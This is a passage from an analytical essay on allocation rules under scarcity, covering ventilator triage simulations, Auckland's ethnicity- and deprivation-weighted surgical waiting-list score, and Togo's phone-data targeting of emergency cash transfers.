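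Most of these rules never decided who got a ventilator. The deprivation point began as a proposal and entered Pittsburgh's model policy. Pennsylvania adopted a guideline that used age as a tiebreaker, and federal civil-rights officials reviewed and allowed it. In *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources*, White and Lo defended New Jersey's framework for allocating beds and ventilators against critics who wanted it to do more for equity. In the six hospitals of the Boston-led study, staff scored real patients, but the researchers only simulated what would have followed. Los Angeles County came close to activating crisis standards. In the New York City hospital system that Walsh and colleagues studied, every patient who needed a ventilator in spring 2020 got one, even though demand far exceeded the system's pre-pandemic supply.

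Staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans did ration care in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina cut off the hospital and its power failed. Echenique and colleagues describe how the staff sorted patients into three groups, evacuating first those who could walk and last the critically ill. They had to improvise, without a score or an index. The nearest real use of extra priority for disadvantage was for a drug. Lively reports that one large American health system used similar criteria to allocate remdesivir, an antiviral treatment for COVID-19. None of these accounts describes a patient who gained or lost a ventilator because of where they lived.

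### Lives saved in simulation

Because there is so little experience of real rationing, the evidence on who would live and die comes from simulations. Herington and colleagues applied six rules to the Rochester patients, who had all received ventilators between April 2020 and May 2021. They assumed that patients who got a ventilator in the simulation would have the same outcome as in reality, and that the others would die. The table shows the results with one ventilator for every two patients. Extra lives are those saved compared with a lottery, per 1,000 patients in each group.

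| Rule | Survivors per 1,000 | Extra lives, all patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | – | – | – | – |
| Maryland | 371 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |
| New York | 376 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| SOFA score without tiers | 380 | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| Colorado | 389 | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 392 | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |

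All the SOFA rules save slightly more lives than a lottery. New York's tiers save 13 more people per 1,000, while a rule that ignores organ failure and takes the youngest first saves 29 more. The figure of 29 may be too low, because the simulation compared patients two at a time instead of ranking everyone together. About half of the patients were under 65, and 81% of them survived. Giving them nearly all the ventilators would save about 40 more people per 1,000 than a lottery. But it is legally uncertain whether age can be a criterion, and the Pittsburgh policy uses it only to break ties.

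The rules that use age also save far more Black and Hispanic patients, who were on average 8 and 11 years younger than the White patients. New York's rule comes closest to equal gains for the three groups. Herington and colleagues call choosing it for that reason "levelling down", which means achieving equality by denying some people a benefit without helping anyone else. The term fits much better when New York's rule is compared with an untiered SOFA score, which would save 25 more Black patients and 34 more Hispanic patients per 1,000 in each group, and about one fewer White patient per 1,000. It isn't quite accurate for the comparison with the age rule, since about nine fewer White patients per 1,000 would be saved if New York switched to that rule.

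These differences shrink when the shortage is mild. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, taking the youngest first saves only about three more people per 1,000 than New York's rule. Herington and colleagues suggest that the choice of rule could then depend on simplicity and public acceptance. Extra priority for poor neighbourhoods should also cause fewer additional deaths in a mild shortage, because fewer patients compete for the last places. But their study did not test a deprivation-adjusted rule, so this is a guess. Their simulation also did not let hospitals take ventilators away from patients who were getting worse, which most crisis standards allow.

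Walsh and colleagues have built a simulation from the records of 2,365 patients who went on ventilators in the New York City system between March and June 2020. It compares eight allocation strategies, including a lottery, first come first served, New York's tiers and the Pittsburgh rule with its deprivation point. Rationing begins when demand passes 250 ventilators, 95% of the number the system owned before the pandemic. Each day the program reassesses patients as each strategy's schedule requires. Because all of these patients received ventilators, the simulation can count how many survivors each strategy would have turned away. Walsh and colleagues have run each strategy 10,000 times but have not yet published the survival results.

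New York is a difficult place to test the deprivation point. The main analysis gives the point to patients whose area scores 8 or more on the Area Deprivation Index, and high property prices probably keep many of the city's poor neighbourhoods below that level. If few patients qualify, a rule with the point could appear to save as many lives as one without it only because the point was rarely given. Walsh and colleagues also ran an analysis with the Social Vulnerability Index, which ranks areas on 15 social factors such as unemployment and disability. That analysis should give a better estimate of how the point would affect the number of lives saved and whom it would help.

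## Auckland's surgical waiting lists and the equity adjustor

From 31 October 2022 until August 2024, Auckland hospitals used a formula called the equity adjustor to rank patients waiting for elective surgery, meaning operations that can be scheduled in advance. The score combined clinical priority, time on the list, ethnicity, the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood and whether the patient lived outside Auckland. Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, and Pacific people, whose families come from islands such as Samoa and Tonga, generally gained points faster than other patients with the same clinical priority.

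A specialist first decided whether a patient needed an operation, usually with a points system called Clinical Priority Assessment Criteria, and put the patient in a category from P1, for urgent cases and cancer, to P4, for the most routine. The usual target times for surgery were 14 days for P1, 42 for P2, 84 for P3 and 120 or more for P4. The equity adjustor score then set the order in which booking staff contacted people.

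Much of the detail became public only in September 2023, when Health New Zealand, the national health service, published internal papers in response to an official-information request. The fullest account is its *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024), the report of an independent panel led by the epidemiologist Rod Jackson.

### From a urology pilot to every elective list

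Auckland tried two simpler methods in 2020. One moved Māori and Pacific patients from P4 up to P3, and the other, in the heart service, credited them with 30 extra days of waiting. Health New Zealand's working paper *Pro-equity prioritisation* describes a problem with each. Patients who moved up from P4 had often waited so long that they went ahead of Māori and Pacific patients already in P3. The 30-day credit did little for people at the bottom of the list, because new patients with higher priority kept going ahead of them. A score that keeps rising with time waited avoids this second problem, since anyone who waits long enough eventually reaches the top.

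The urology service began using such a score in 2020. The table shows its points, from Health New Zealand's *Equity Adjusted Risk Score* (2021).

| Category | Ordinary points | Points for Māori and Pacific patients | Days to reach 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 a day from day 1 | 5 a day from day 1 | 15, or 12 with the adjustment |
| P2 | 3 a day from day 20 | 4 a day from day 20 | 39, or 34 |
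| P3 | 2 a day from day 50 | 3 a day from day 50 | 79, or 69 |
| P4 | 1 a day from day 100 | 2 a day from day 100 | 159, or 129 |

With the extra point a day, a P1 patient reached 60 points three days sooner and a P4 patient a month sooner. In the table, the adjusted rate in each category equals the ordinary rate in the category above but starts later. Intended or not, this safeguard meant that no patient could overtake someone in a higher category who had waited just as long.

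The pilot's results were hard to interpret. In October 2020, Māori patients in P4 had been waiting 73 days on average, compared with 105 for patients who were neither Māori nor Pacific. By February 2021, the averages were 122 and 119 days. *Proposed pro-equity prioritisation model for planned care* (Vykopal, 2022) reports that over the longer period to mid-2022, average waits improved relative to others for Māori patients but hardly at all for Pacific patients. Vykopal, who worked on performance improvement at the hospital, also pointed out that the service had no clear baseline, had changed the points along the way and had brought in navigators, staff who help patients with obstacles such as transport.

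Vykopal warned that averages can also hide failure. If Māori patients who can easily get to hospital receive early dates while those who struggle to get there keep waiting, the average wait for Māori may match everyone else's even though the people the hospital most wanted to help are no better off. The proposal therefore recommended tracking the longest waits.

Vykopal's proposal added points for deprivation and a further allowance for Māori patients. Auckland applied the new version to about 25 services in October 2022. The Northland district adopted it for urology and orthopaedics in April 2023, and Auckland extended it to first specialist appointments in June. The city's two other health districts considered it but did not adopt it.

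### How the score added up

The formula comes from guidelines by Khokhar (2022), in *Equity Adjustor*. A patient starts with S points, which depend on her clinical priority, ethnicity and specialty. She earns *a* points a day at first, then *b* points a day from day *k*. D is the deprivation decile of her neighbourhood, from 1 for the least deprived to 10 for the most, and R is 20 if she lives outside Auckland and 0 if she doesn't. Once she has waited d days, with d at least k, her score is

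S + a × (k − 1) + b × (d − k + 1) + d × (D − 1)/50 + R.

Before day k, the second and third terms are replaced by a × d.

Each service could choose its own values. The faster points usually began shortly before the target date, and in some categories the starting day depended on ethnicity. In general surgery, for example, Māori and Pacific patients in P3 began earning them on day 90, and other P3 patients on day 110.

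Khokhar's worked example is a Māori patient in P2 who lives outside Auckland in a decile 9 area. She has waited 436 days, more than ten times the usual target.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 160 |
| First 35 days | 35 × 1.6 | 56 |
| Next 401 days | 401 × 7 | 2,807 |
| Deprivation | 436 × 8/50 | 69.8 |
| Home outside Auckland | | 20 |
| Total | | 3,112.8 |

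The faster points make up 90% of the total. By this stage each day of waiting adds about 7 points, so living in a decile 9 area puts her only ten days ahead of an otherwise identical patient from a decile 1 area. Living outside Auckland puts her three days ahead.

### A booking threshold set by capacity

Booking staff contacted everyone whose score had reached the booking threshold, which each service set according to how many operations it could do. In Khokhar's example, a service has 600 people on its list, does 25 operations a week and books four weeks ahead. It should have 100 people booked at any time, or 17% of the list, so the threshold is the score at the 83rd percentile. If the hundredth person in the queue has 1,250 points, everyone with 1,250 or more gets a date.

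Clinical directors generally reviewed the thresholds every fortnight and could tell staff to book a patient who scored below them. When capacity is fixed, giving one group extra points can raise the threshold for everybody else. Khokhar warned services about this and added that some would probably find no set of points that met all the targets.

The points could change how the delay is shared, but only more operations or fewer patients could shorten the average wait. If the list stays at 600 and everyone on it eventually has one of the 25 weekly operations, the average wait is 600/25, or 24 weeks, whatever the order. That is twice the P3 target.

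### Overtaking patients with higher clinical priority

Because points build up as patients wait, a patient could overtake someone in a higher clinical category. Under Khokhar's settings, leaving out deprivation and location, a Māori P1 patient starts with 250 points, then earns 2.2 a day for nine days and 9 a day after that. On day 14, her target date, she has 314.8. A P2 patient who is also Māori and has waited 50 days has 160 + 56 + 15 × 7 = 321, which puts him or her ahead for reasons unrelated to ethnicity.

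Vykopal wanted long-waiting patients to be able to do this, but warned that under the new score a shortage of operations could lengthen the wait for every category, whereas on a traditional list it mostly affects the lowest. With so many people already overdue, the new score would probably push high-priority patients to the limit of their recommended times immediately. Vykopal proposed choosing the points carefully and continuing to monitor the waits.

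The designers intended that nobody should overtake a higher-priority patient who had waited equally long. The panel found that the urology settings of December 2023 broke this rule. Once both had waited long enough, a Māori patient in P3 would overtake a P1 patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific and lived in one of Auckland's least deprived areas. This would happen after 145 days if the Māori patient came from a highly deprived area outside the city. If she too lived in one of Auckland's least deprived areas, it would happen after 160 days, so deprivation and distance together made a difference of only 15 days.

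The panel noted that most P1 patients would have had a booking long before then, because their target was 14 days. But according to the pilot report, the longest-waiting P1 urology patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific had been on the list for 241 days in February 2021. That patient may have been unfit for surgery or may have asked to wait, and staff told the panel that they checked for such crossings by hand. Health New Zealand (2023) told a member of the public that the tool helped order patients "within each clinical category". That was the aim, but the arithmetic did not guarantee it.

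### How much ethnicity and deprivation counted

Over a year on the list, the day points began to accrue faster had the largest effect on a patient's score, followed by ethnicity. Deprivation and distance had little effect. A Māori patient in one of Auckland's least deprived areas scored almost as much as a Māori patient with the same priority in a highly deprived area outside the city.

The panel also examined a tool from the Southern district, at the other end of the country, whose designers made nearly the opposite choice. From May 2023, staff there could choose to use it, mainly for routine patients. Patients received 0.4 points for each full target period they waited, which was 112 days for a routine operation. They received up to 3 points for deprivation, up to 2 for emergency visits or rural residence, and 1 for Māori or Pacific ethnicity. On the routine list, ethnicity was therefore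 worth 280 days of waiting, and living in a decile 10 area instead of a decile 1 area was worth 756 days.

Under Khokhar's P2 settings in Auckland, the same difference in deprivation was worth about nine days after a year. Even on Southern's semi-urgent list, a closer comparison, it was worth 378 days. Both districts wanted to reduce the same inequalities and used the same deprivation index, so at least one of them must have given deprivation a weight that was far from right.

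Neither district derived its weights from data. In Auckland, an analyst and a surgeon chose the first settings from past trends, discussion and a general sense of what would work, then adjusted them as they watched the waiting times. They kept no record of the changes. Southern's designers intended waiting time to make up 40% of the score, but they set no upper limit on the points for waiting and made them build up so slowly that a routine patient had only 1.3 after a year.

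### The dispute of June 2023

The tool had been running for more than seven months when the press reported it. The NZ Herald dated the policy to February 2023, when Auckland introduced an updated version, and reported that several surgeons were upset. One was "disgusted", according to RNZ's *Health NZ drops tool that factored in ethnicity for waitlists* (2024). Others told the Herald that a patient's medical condition must determine urgency and that it was "ethically challenging to treat anyone based on race" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2023). Vykopal's proposal had rated opposition on principle as unlikely.

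Shane Reti, a doctor who was then the opposition National Party's health spokesman, said only health need should decide the order of surgery. In a party statement, he accepted that Māori and Pacific people had suffered historical inequity, but wanted to address it through housing, education and the cost of living, "not by disadvantaging others". The Labour prime minister, Chris Hipkins, stopped any further rollout and asked for a review. He wanted to be sure that the hospitals had not replaced one form of discrimination with another.

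Many doctors supported the tool. Morgan Edwards, president of the New Zealand Society of Anaesthetists, argued that Māori patients often face barriers to seeing a family doctor, getting a referral and attending appointments before they reach a surgical list. Perry reported that Rāwiri McKree-Jansen, chief medical officer of the Māori Health Authority, called the policy the quickest and best route to equity. The Royal Australasian College of Surgeons also backed it. When reporters put this to Christopher Luxon, the National leader, he called it a difference of opinion.

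Reti's principle relies on the clinical categories measuring need well, and the panel found reasons to doubt that they do. Specialists applied the criteria differently from one district to another, and in a 2004 study only about a fifth of surgeons thought they prioritised patients effectively. In a 2006 study of heart bypass surgery, Māori and Pacific patients received slightly higher clinical scores than others, but doctors did not give them correspondingly higher priority in the end.

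If that pattern holds generally, the categories understate Māori and Pacific need. An adjustment would then bring patients closer to one standard of need, as the lower threshold did for the imaginary poor district whose scores were too low. Reti could accept an adjustment for that reason. But one old study of one operation is weak evidence, and it can't show how many points the adjustment should be.

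### Whether deprivation and distance would be enough

RNZ reports that ACT party leader David Seymour accused the government of treating New Zealanders differently based on their ancestry. His party argued that clinical need, time waited, distance and deprivation were enough to rank patients fairly.

The formula gave this objection some force. A prosperous Māori patient received nearly the whole adjustment, while a poor patient who was neither Māori nor Pacific gained the equivalent of only about two weeks' wait, even if she lived outside Auckland. But removing ethnicity would not have increased the poor patient's adjustment. Unless deprivation and distance were given much larger weights, only two of ACT's four factors, clinical priority and time waited, would have mattered much in practice.

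Maxine Ronald, a Māori surgeon in Northland, argued that ethnicity is a risk in its own right. She said breast cancer survival differs between rich and poor areas for other women but not for Māori women. Wealth therefore does not seem to protect Māori women as it protects others, according to the Royal Australasian College of Surgeons' *Equity adjustor tool a step in the right direction*. The panel likewise cited research linking poorer access, lower-quality care and racism to worse Māori health, whatever a person's economic position. A neighbourhood index also misses poor people in better-off areas, so ethnicity may capture some disadvantage that the index does not.

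These are good reasons to doubt that deprivation explains everything about Māori health. They don't show whether Māori patients in Auckland waited longer for surgery than other patients with the same priority, deprivation and distance from hospital, which is the disparity the tool was supposed to correct. Auckland's waiting-list records could have helped to answer this, but nobody had used them to check.

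The panel described an analysis that would take everyone on the list on one date, follow them for a year or more, and estimate how quickly each group received surgery after allowing for the other factors and for patients who died while waiting. If the ethnic gap disappeared after these adjustments, ACT would be right about delays on the list. If it persisted, analysts could use its size to estimate how many points were needed.

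Even then, the two sides might disagree about what the points were for. Points that correct slow booking should stop once waits are equal, but points that make up for a late referral should go further, so that Māori patients wait less time on the surgical list than other people. The tool's supporters gave both reasons, but its designers never specified how much of the adjustment each justified.

### The Treaty and the law

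Auckland gave Māori patients more points than Pacific patients because of Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown, holds that the treaty requires "active protection" of Māori health. The duty grows stronger when differences in health are marked and persistent, but it does not automatically privilege Māori as a group.

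Waiting times alone could not have justified giving Māori patients more points than Pacific patients. In the pilot, both groups had received the same adjustment, and Pacific patients were the ones whose waits hardly improved. Life expectancy is 73.4 years for Māori men, 75.4 for Pacific men and 81 for men of European or other descent. These figures support priority for both groups much more clearly than they support higher priority for Māori. The higher priority rests on a specific obligation to Māori, and someone who rejects that obligation could still accept the rest of the adjustment.

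In *The ethics of factoring equity into clinical priority-setting*, a briefing for the panel, the ethicists Jonas and Wensley (2024) start from the equal worth of everyone's health. They argue that because injustice gives some groups worse prospects of good health, ignoring it would fail to treat people as equals. They draw on Rawls's principle of extra weight for the worst-off and conclude that an adjustor is ethically required in New Zealand's present circumstances. In their view, it would be justified only while the health system is inequitable, and only if it is proportionate.

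Rawls's principle is easier to apply to surgical waiting lists than to ventilators, since most patients who are moved down a list still have their operation later. But Jonas and Wensley point out that elective lists include cancer and heart surgery, and that in an overstretched system a patient's place in the queue can determine whether they are treated at all. This strengthens the case for correcting injustice, but also increases the potential harm to patients who are moved down. Their briefing did not assess Auckland's weights.

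New Zealand law also distinguishes the principle from the weights. Under section 19(2) of the Bill of Rights Act 1990, measures taken in good faith to help people disadvantaged by discrimination are not discrimination, and section 73 of the Human Rights Act 1993 has a similar rule. In March 2024 the panel described the Pae Ora (Healthy Futures) Act 2022 as requiring Health New Zealand to pursue equitable outcomes. But such measures must be rational and proportionate to the disadvantage, so the health service needs evidence for them and has to keep evaluating them.

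The panel concluded that a tool of this kind is "legally and ethically justifiable" where inequities are demonstrable. This supports using such adjustments, including ones for ethnicity. But nobody had measured the delay that Auckland's points were meant to offset, so nobody could show that the points were proportionate.

### What the panel could not measure

The panel could not tell whether either tool had reduced inequality. Both districts had introduced other measures at the same time, such as navigators and a drive to treat people who had waited more than a year, and neither had decided in advance what to measure. Most staff the panel interviewed thought the tools had helped as part of this package, but interviewees in the north could not fully explain how their tool worked.

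One graph that appeared in several internal reports seemed to show that the tool had worked, because the longest waits in P4 had differed between ethnic groups before the tool and became equal soon after. But other graphs showed mixed results, and some waits had begun to improve earlier. Auckland also had only 35 P4 patients across all specialties in July 2022, so the waits in that graph may have depended on a handful of people.

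The panel also found no evidence of harm, but little evidence was available because hospitals did not routinely record whether patients got worse, suffered or died because they had waited longer. Moving some people up the list must have moved others down, and the panel could not say what happened to those patients.

### Withdrawal and what followed

The panel recommended that the two districts keep their tools for the time being, provided they rebuilt the weights from data and then kept them unchanged long enough to measure the effect. Health New Zealand rejected this recommendation but accepted the other five. It wanted "a fundamental relook" rather than further development of tools the panel had found were not robust. Southern had stopped using its tool in November 2023 and Northland had also stopped, so the August 2024 decision ended the use of the last remaining tool, in Auckland.

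There were also political reasons to withdraw the tool. National and ACT had promised to remove ethnicity from the ranking and were by then in government, with Reti as health minister. He supported the withdrawal and repeated that health need should come first. The technical reason was genuine but did not require withdrawal. The same faults had led the panel to recommend repairing the tool while it stayed in use.

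Auckland returned to its earlier system, which had never been tested in the same way. The panel's remit did not include a full evaluation of the clinical criteria, many of which nobody had validated. The panel did find clear evidence that Māori and Pacific patients, and people in deprived or remote areas, waited longer under the usual arrangements. Losing the adjustor probably made little difference to people in deprived or remote areas, because deprivation and distance had added so little to their scores. Māori and Pacific patients had more to lose, but the size of their loss is unknown because there is no measure of what they had gained.

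Health New Zealand promised to examine prioritisation across the country, but the government's later plans focus more on the number of operations and the longest waits. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's progress report for late 2025, *Shorter wait times for elective treatment* (2026), describes standard guidance for managing lists and booking "by clinical priority and time waiting". Hospitals also make individual plans for patients who have waited more than 500 days. The report does not mention points for ethnicity, deprivation or distance.

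Districts in New Zealand had long required different clinical scores before putting a patient on the surgical waiting list, partly because their capacity differed. In 2025 Health New Zealand was standardising these thresholds, which was expected to add 7% to the waiting list, according to RNZ's *Health NZ aims to cut surgery waitlists by outsourcing to private hospitals* (2025). A common threshold treats similar patients alike wherever they live, but without more operations, some patients who would have been refused a place on the list will wait on it instead.

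Capacity has grown, partly through private hospitals, but waits remain long. In March 2026, 64.9% of patients had waited less than four months, up from 62.0% in September 2023 but far below the 95% target, according to a later DPMC progress report. This national figure would be the same whether the long waits were spread evenly or fell mostly on Māori, Pacific, poor or rural patients.

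## Togo's emergency cash transfers by canton and phone data

When COVID-19 reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no list of poor households, whereas Auckland's booking staff had a list of patients and a census-based deprivation index. More than half of Togo's eight million people lived in poverty, and nine in ten workers had informal jobs, so employers' records covered few workers. The last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth.

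The government launched a cash programme called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewe, on 8 April. A small team at the digital ministry built its platform in ten days, according to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021). The platform relied on the voter roll, which covered about 87% of adults and recorded where they lived and what work they did. People applied by dialling a short code on any mobile phone, and the money went to a mobile account. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20.

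At first, Novissi paid informal workers in areas under lockdown, about 510,000 of them in and around the capital, Lomé. In August 2020 the government locked down the rural canton of Soudou because of an outbreak and made every adult there eligible except civil servants. It paid 5,680 people, or 85% of the canton's adults. An equally poor trader in a canton without an outbreak got nothing, but she was still free to work. The payments made up for earnings that the government had cut off, so this rule needed no estimate of anyone's poverty.

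The next phase aimed instead to reach the poorest people in the countryside. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, financed it. Between November 2020 and August 2021, women received $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months each, according to the research centre J-PAL.

### Choosing cantons by satellite and people by phone

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped Togo's government choose recipients in two steps, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022).

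The government first limited the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. It chose that number to focus on the poorest villages without concentrating too heavily on a few regions. To rank the cantons, researchers used a model trained with household surveys from neighbouring countries to identify features of satellite images that go with wealth, such as metal roofs and good roads. The model estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, and the researchers calculated a population-weighted average for each canton.

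The second step chose people within those cantons. In September 2020, interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers, asked about their households and possessions, and completed 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate daily consumption, a survey-based poverty score like the one Colombia uses. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict this estimate from about a thousand features of each person's phone use, such as calls at night, mobile-money balances and the towers that carried the calls, and used the model to score all 5.7 million subscribers in the country.

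Location affected this second step too. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey-based estimates, and a version that used only the places where people made calls reached 0.35. The phone score was therefore largely a finer poverty map. It was also more accurate in some regions than in others, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022).

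### How the budget set the threshold

The programme had money for about 57,000 of the roughly 580,000 people in the 100 cantons, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*. It paid applicants whose estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day. Unlike in most of the medical examples, a low score qualifies, but capacity still sets the threshold. Five months of payments came to about $70 a person, or $4 million for 57,000 people.

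Aiken and colleagues estimate that 174,425 voters in the eligible cantons were below the poverty threshold of $1.25, but people tried to register with only 69,753 phones that fell below it. The programme could afford that threshold only because most of the people below it never applied. If they all had, the money would have covered about a third of them. The team encouraged applications through local radio, posters and hundreds of thousands of text messages. Because the budget was fixed, the programme would have had to lower the threshold if this campaign had attracted more eligible applicants.

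### Errors compared with the alternatives

To evaluate the method, Aiken and colleagues simulated paying 29% of the people in their phone survey, the share of registrants the budget could cover. They then counted how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. For the national comparison, they used an in-person survey from 2018 and 2019, limited to 4,171 households with active phone numbers.

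| Who gets paid first | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest phone score | 53% | 50% |
| People in the poorest prefectures (districts made up of cantons) | 61% | 55% |
| People in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, as in Novissi's first phase | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers, the poorest occupation | 59% | 48% |
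| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest survey-based score, if a full registry existed | – | 37% |

Each method selects as many people as there are poor people to find, so its inclusion and exclusion errors are equal. In the 100 cantons, the phone model would find 47% of the poorest, compared with 39% for the better of the two geographic methods and 30% for a lottery. With 57,000 places, it would reach roughly 4,600 to 8,000 more of the poorest than geographic targeting, in line with the gain GiveDirectly reported from an earlier version of the study. The informal-worker rule, which was meant to replace lost earnings rather than find the poorest, would do worse than a lottery.

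Paying farm workers first is a serious alternative to the phone model. It misses only slightly more of the poorest people in the 100 cantons and slightly fewer nationally. It needs no phone records, and a refused applicant could understand it. The government had occupations on the voter roll, although Aiken and colleagues regard their result as a best-case estimate for such a rule.

The comparison with a full registry probably overstates how well the registry would perform, because the researchers built and tested the survey-based score on the same households. In practice such a score becomes less accurate as it ages, and so does the phone model. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest fell by 10–14%, which nearly eliminated the advantage over geographic targeting.

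A larger doubt about the figures for the 100 cantons is that the phone survey did not measure consumption, so "the poorest" means the people with the lowest survey-based scores. Those scores explain 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version built for rural areas explains only 17%. The 53% figure therefore measures how well one estimate reproduces another. The team had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021 that could have resolved this doubt, but had to postpone it when COVID-19 returned.

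### Welfare and fairness

Counting errors gives the same weight to wrongly excluding someone just below the threshold as to wrongly excluding someone who is destitute. Aiken and colleagues therefore also compared the methods using a welfare formula common in development economics, −1/(2c²), where c is a person's consumption. This formula gives priority to the worst-off, since an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2.

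With a budget of $4 million, the phone model produced more welfare in the 100 cantons than any other method feasible at the time. In the national simulation, it did about as well as geographic targeting. Every method did better than dividing the money equally among everyone, provided the number of recipients and the payment size were well chosen.

Researchers tested the fairness of each method by comparing the share of each group it would pay with the share that was poor. They grouped people by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. No method matched the two shares in every group, and the largest gaps came from geographic targeting. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

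That result applies only to households with phones, and mostly to the people who head them. In rural Togo, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. The test therefore leaves out this gap in ownership, which may have been the programme's largest disadvantage for women.

### A household on the wrong side of a canton border

The eligibility threshold is in effect $1.25 a day per person in the 100th poorest canton and zero in the 101st. Suppose a family in the 101st lives on $1.10 a day per person, and another family a few hundred metres away in the 100th lives on $1.20. If the phone model estimates both correctly, a woman in the second family can receive $77.50 over five months, while the first family, which is poorer, gets nothing.

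A sharp border is harder to defend because the ranking of cantons is imprecise. Across cantons, the correlation between the satellite estimates and average consumption in the national survey was only 0.57, although the survey included few households in each canton. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty in their own satellite model, which is about as accurate as the best published ones. For a typical African neighbourhood, the range that should contain the true value 90% of the time was 28.7 points wide on a 100-point wealth index. A range that wide around the average includes about 40% of the neighbourhoods surveyed. Averaging over a whole canton should reduce the error, but the 100th and 101st cantons could easily be in the wrong order.

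The programme also determined eligibility by the canton where a person had registered to vote, so a family could live in an eligible canton and still be refused. Many people in the phone survey could name their village but were unsure of their canton.

The researchers had scored every subscriber in Togo, so the programme could in principle have dropped the canton step and paid the people with the lowest scores anywhere in the country. That would have required a nationwide survey to train the model, and radio and poster campaigns across a much larger area. Alternatively, the programme could have given people in poor cantons a small priority adjustment. A family living just outside one of those cantons would then have missed out on a few cents' adjustment to its score, rather than any chance of a payment.

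The programme grew to cover the 200 poorest cantons and had paid 138,531 people by July 2021, according to Debenedetti. A family in the 101st-poorest canton could then apply, but the cutoff now excluded families in the 201st.

### A household without a phone

Innovations for Poverty Action points out that people in the 100 cantons who had never owned a phone could buy a SIM card, which costs much less than a phone, and register on a neighbour's handset. But the model could score only SIM cards that had been used to call or text between March and September 2020. Anyone who bought their first SIM card in November, when registration opened, had no score and could not qualify, however poor they were.

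This problem was probably common. Of the SIM cards registered in November and December, 27% had no such record. Some were spare cards for people who already had a phone, so the number of applicants in the widow's position is unknown. A programme could give applicants without a record a short interview, or reserve some of the money for people whom village leaders identify.

Registration also kept many people out. The short form required basic reading and some familiarity with phone menus. Of every 100 voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded, after four attempts on average, so a more accurate model would not have helped the other 71.

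### Speed, consent and appeal

Novissi's first phase paid nearly 450,000 people within a week of its launch, selecting them by occupation and place alone. Rural payments based on the phone model began in November, five months after the main lockdowns had ended, so the emergency is a weaker excuse for the model's faults than for those of the first phase. But a full registry would have taken much longer, and Togo was still planning one for 2022. The realistic alternatives in November were geographic targeting and an occupation rule, and the phone model made fewer errors than either.

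Phone data may also be better at identifying people who have long been poor than people whom a crisis has just made poor. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in which Novissi payments improved food security and mental health. Surveys of the recipients showed these gains, but estimates from phone data did not. Phone data may therefore miss recent losses too.

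Consent was limited. People in the phone survey gave informed consent, and applicants accepted an on-screen statement that they agreed to share personal information for the programme. By then the model had scored every subscriber in the country, including millions who never applied. Neither the government nor GiveDirectly saw the phone records or the scores, because the researchers gave them only a list of people to pay.

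Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, interviewed people in rural Togo about phone records. Many did not know what the records contained, and some thought that phone companies stored the content of calls, which suggests that consent given on a screen meant little. Of the 32 villagers interviewed about privacy, 14 spoke of shame if neighbours or relatives learned about their finances, and 9 spoke of jealousy. Experts usually worry about state surveillance instead, but 7 villagers said that sharing the same information with a distant body such as the government did not raise these concerns. In this respect, the phone method may have suited them better than a village meeting to decide who is poor. However, some interviewees believed that the interviewers worked for Novissi, which may have led them to speak more favourably of the government.

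The programme sent rejected applicants a text message saying that they were not eligible at this time. They could ring a call centre, but the published accounts describe no way to contest a score. Because of the privacy safeguards, call-centre staff could not see the scores, so they could neither explain nor correct them. The programme could have handled appeals without phone records by asking applicants the dozen or so questions behind the survey-based score and paying those whose answers put them below the threshold. With an exclusion error of about half, many appeals would have been justified, and the programme would have needed to reserve money for them.

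The people behind the method present it as an addition to such questions. Aiken and colleagues call it a "rapid and cost-effective supplement" for crises and for places where other data are missing or out of date. GiveDirectly says it works best alongside conventional approaches. J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* advises against replacing traditional methods with it when there is time and data for them.

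### Better prediction, more money or more surveys

A government can reach more of the poor by improving its prediction model or by paying more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare the two in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using a mathematical model in which need and predicted need follow bell curves. They find that better prediction helps most when a system explains almost none or almost all of the variation in need. Most real systems fall in between, where raising the share of people served by one percentage point usually finds more of the worst-off than explaining one more percentage point of the variation. The same pattern appeared in records of 274,515 German jobseekers.

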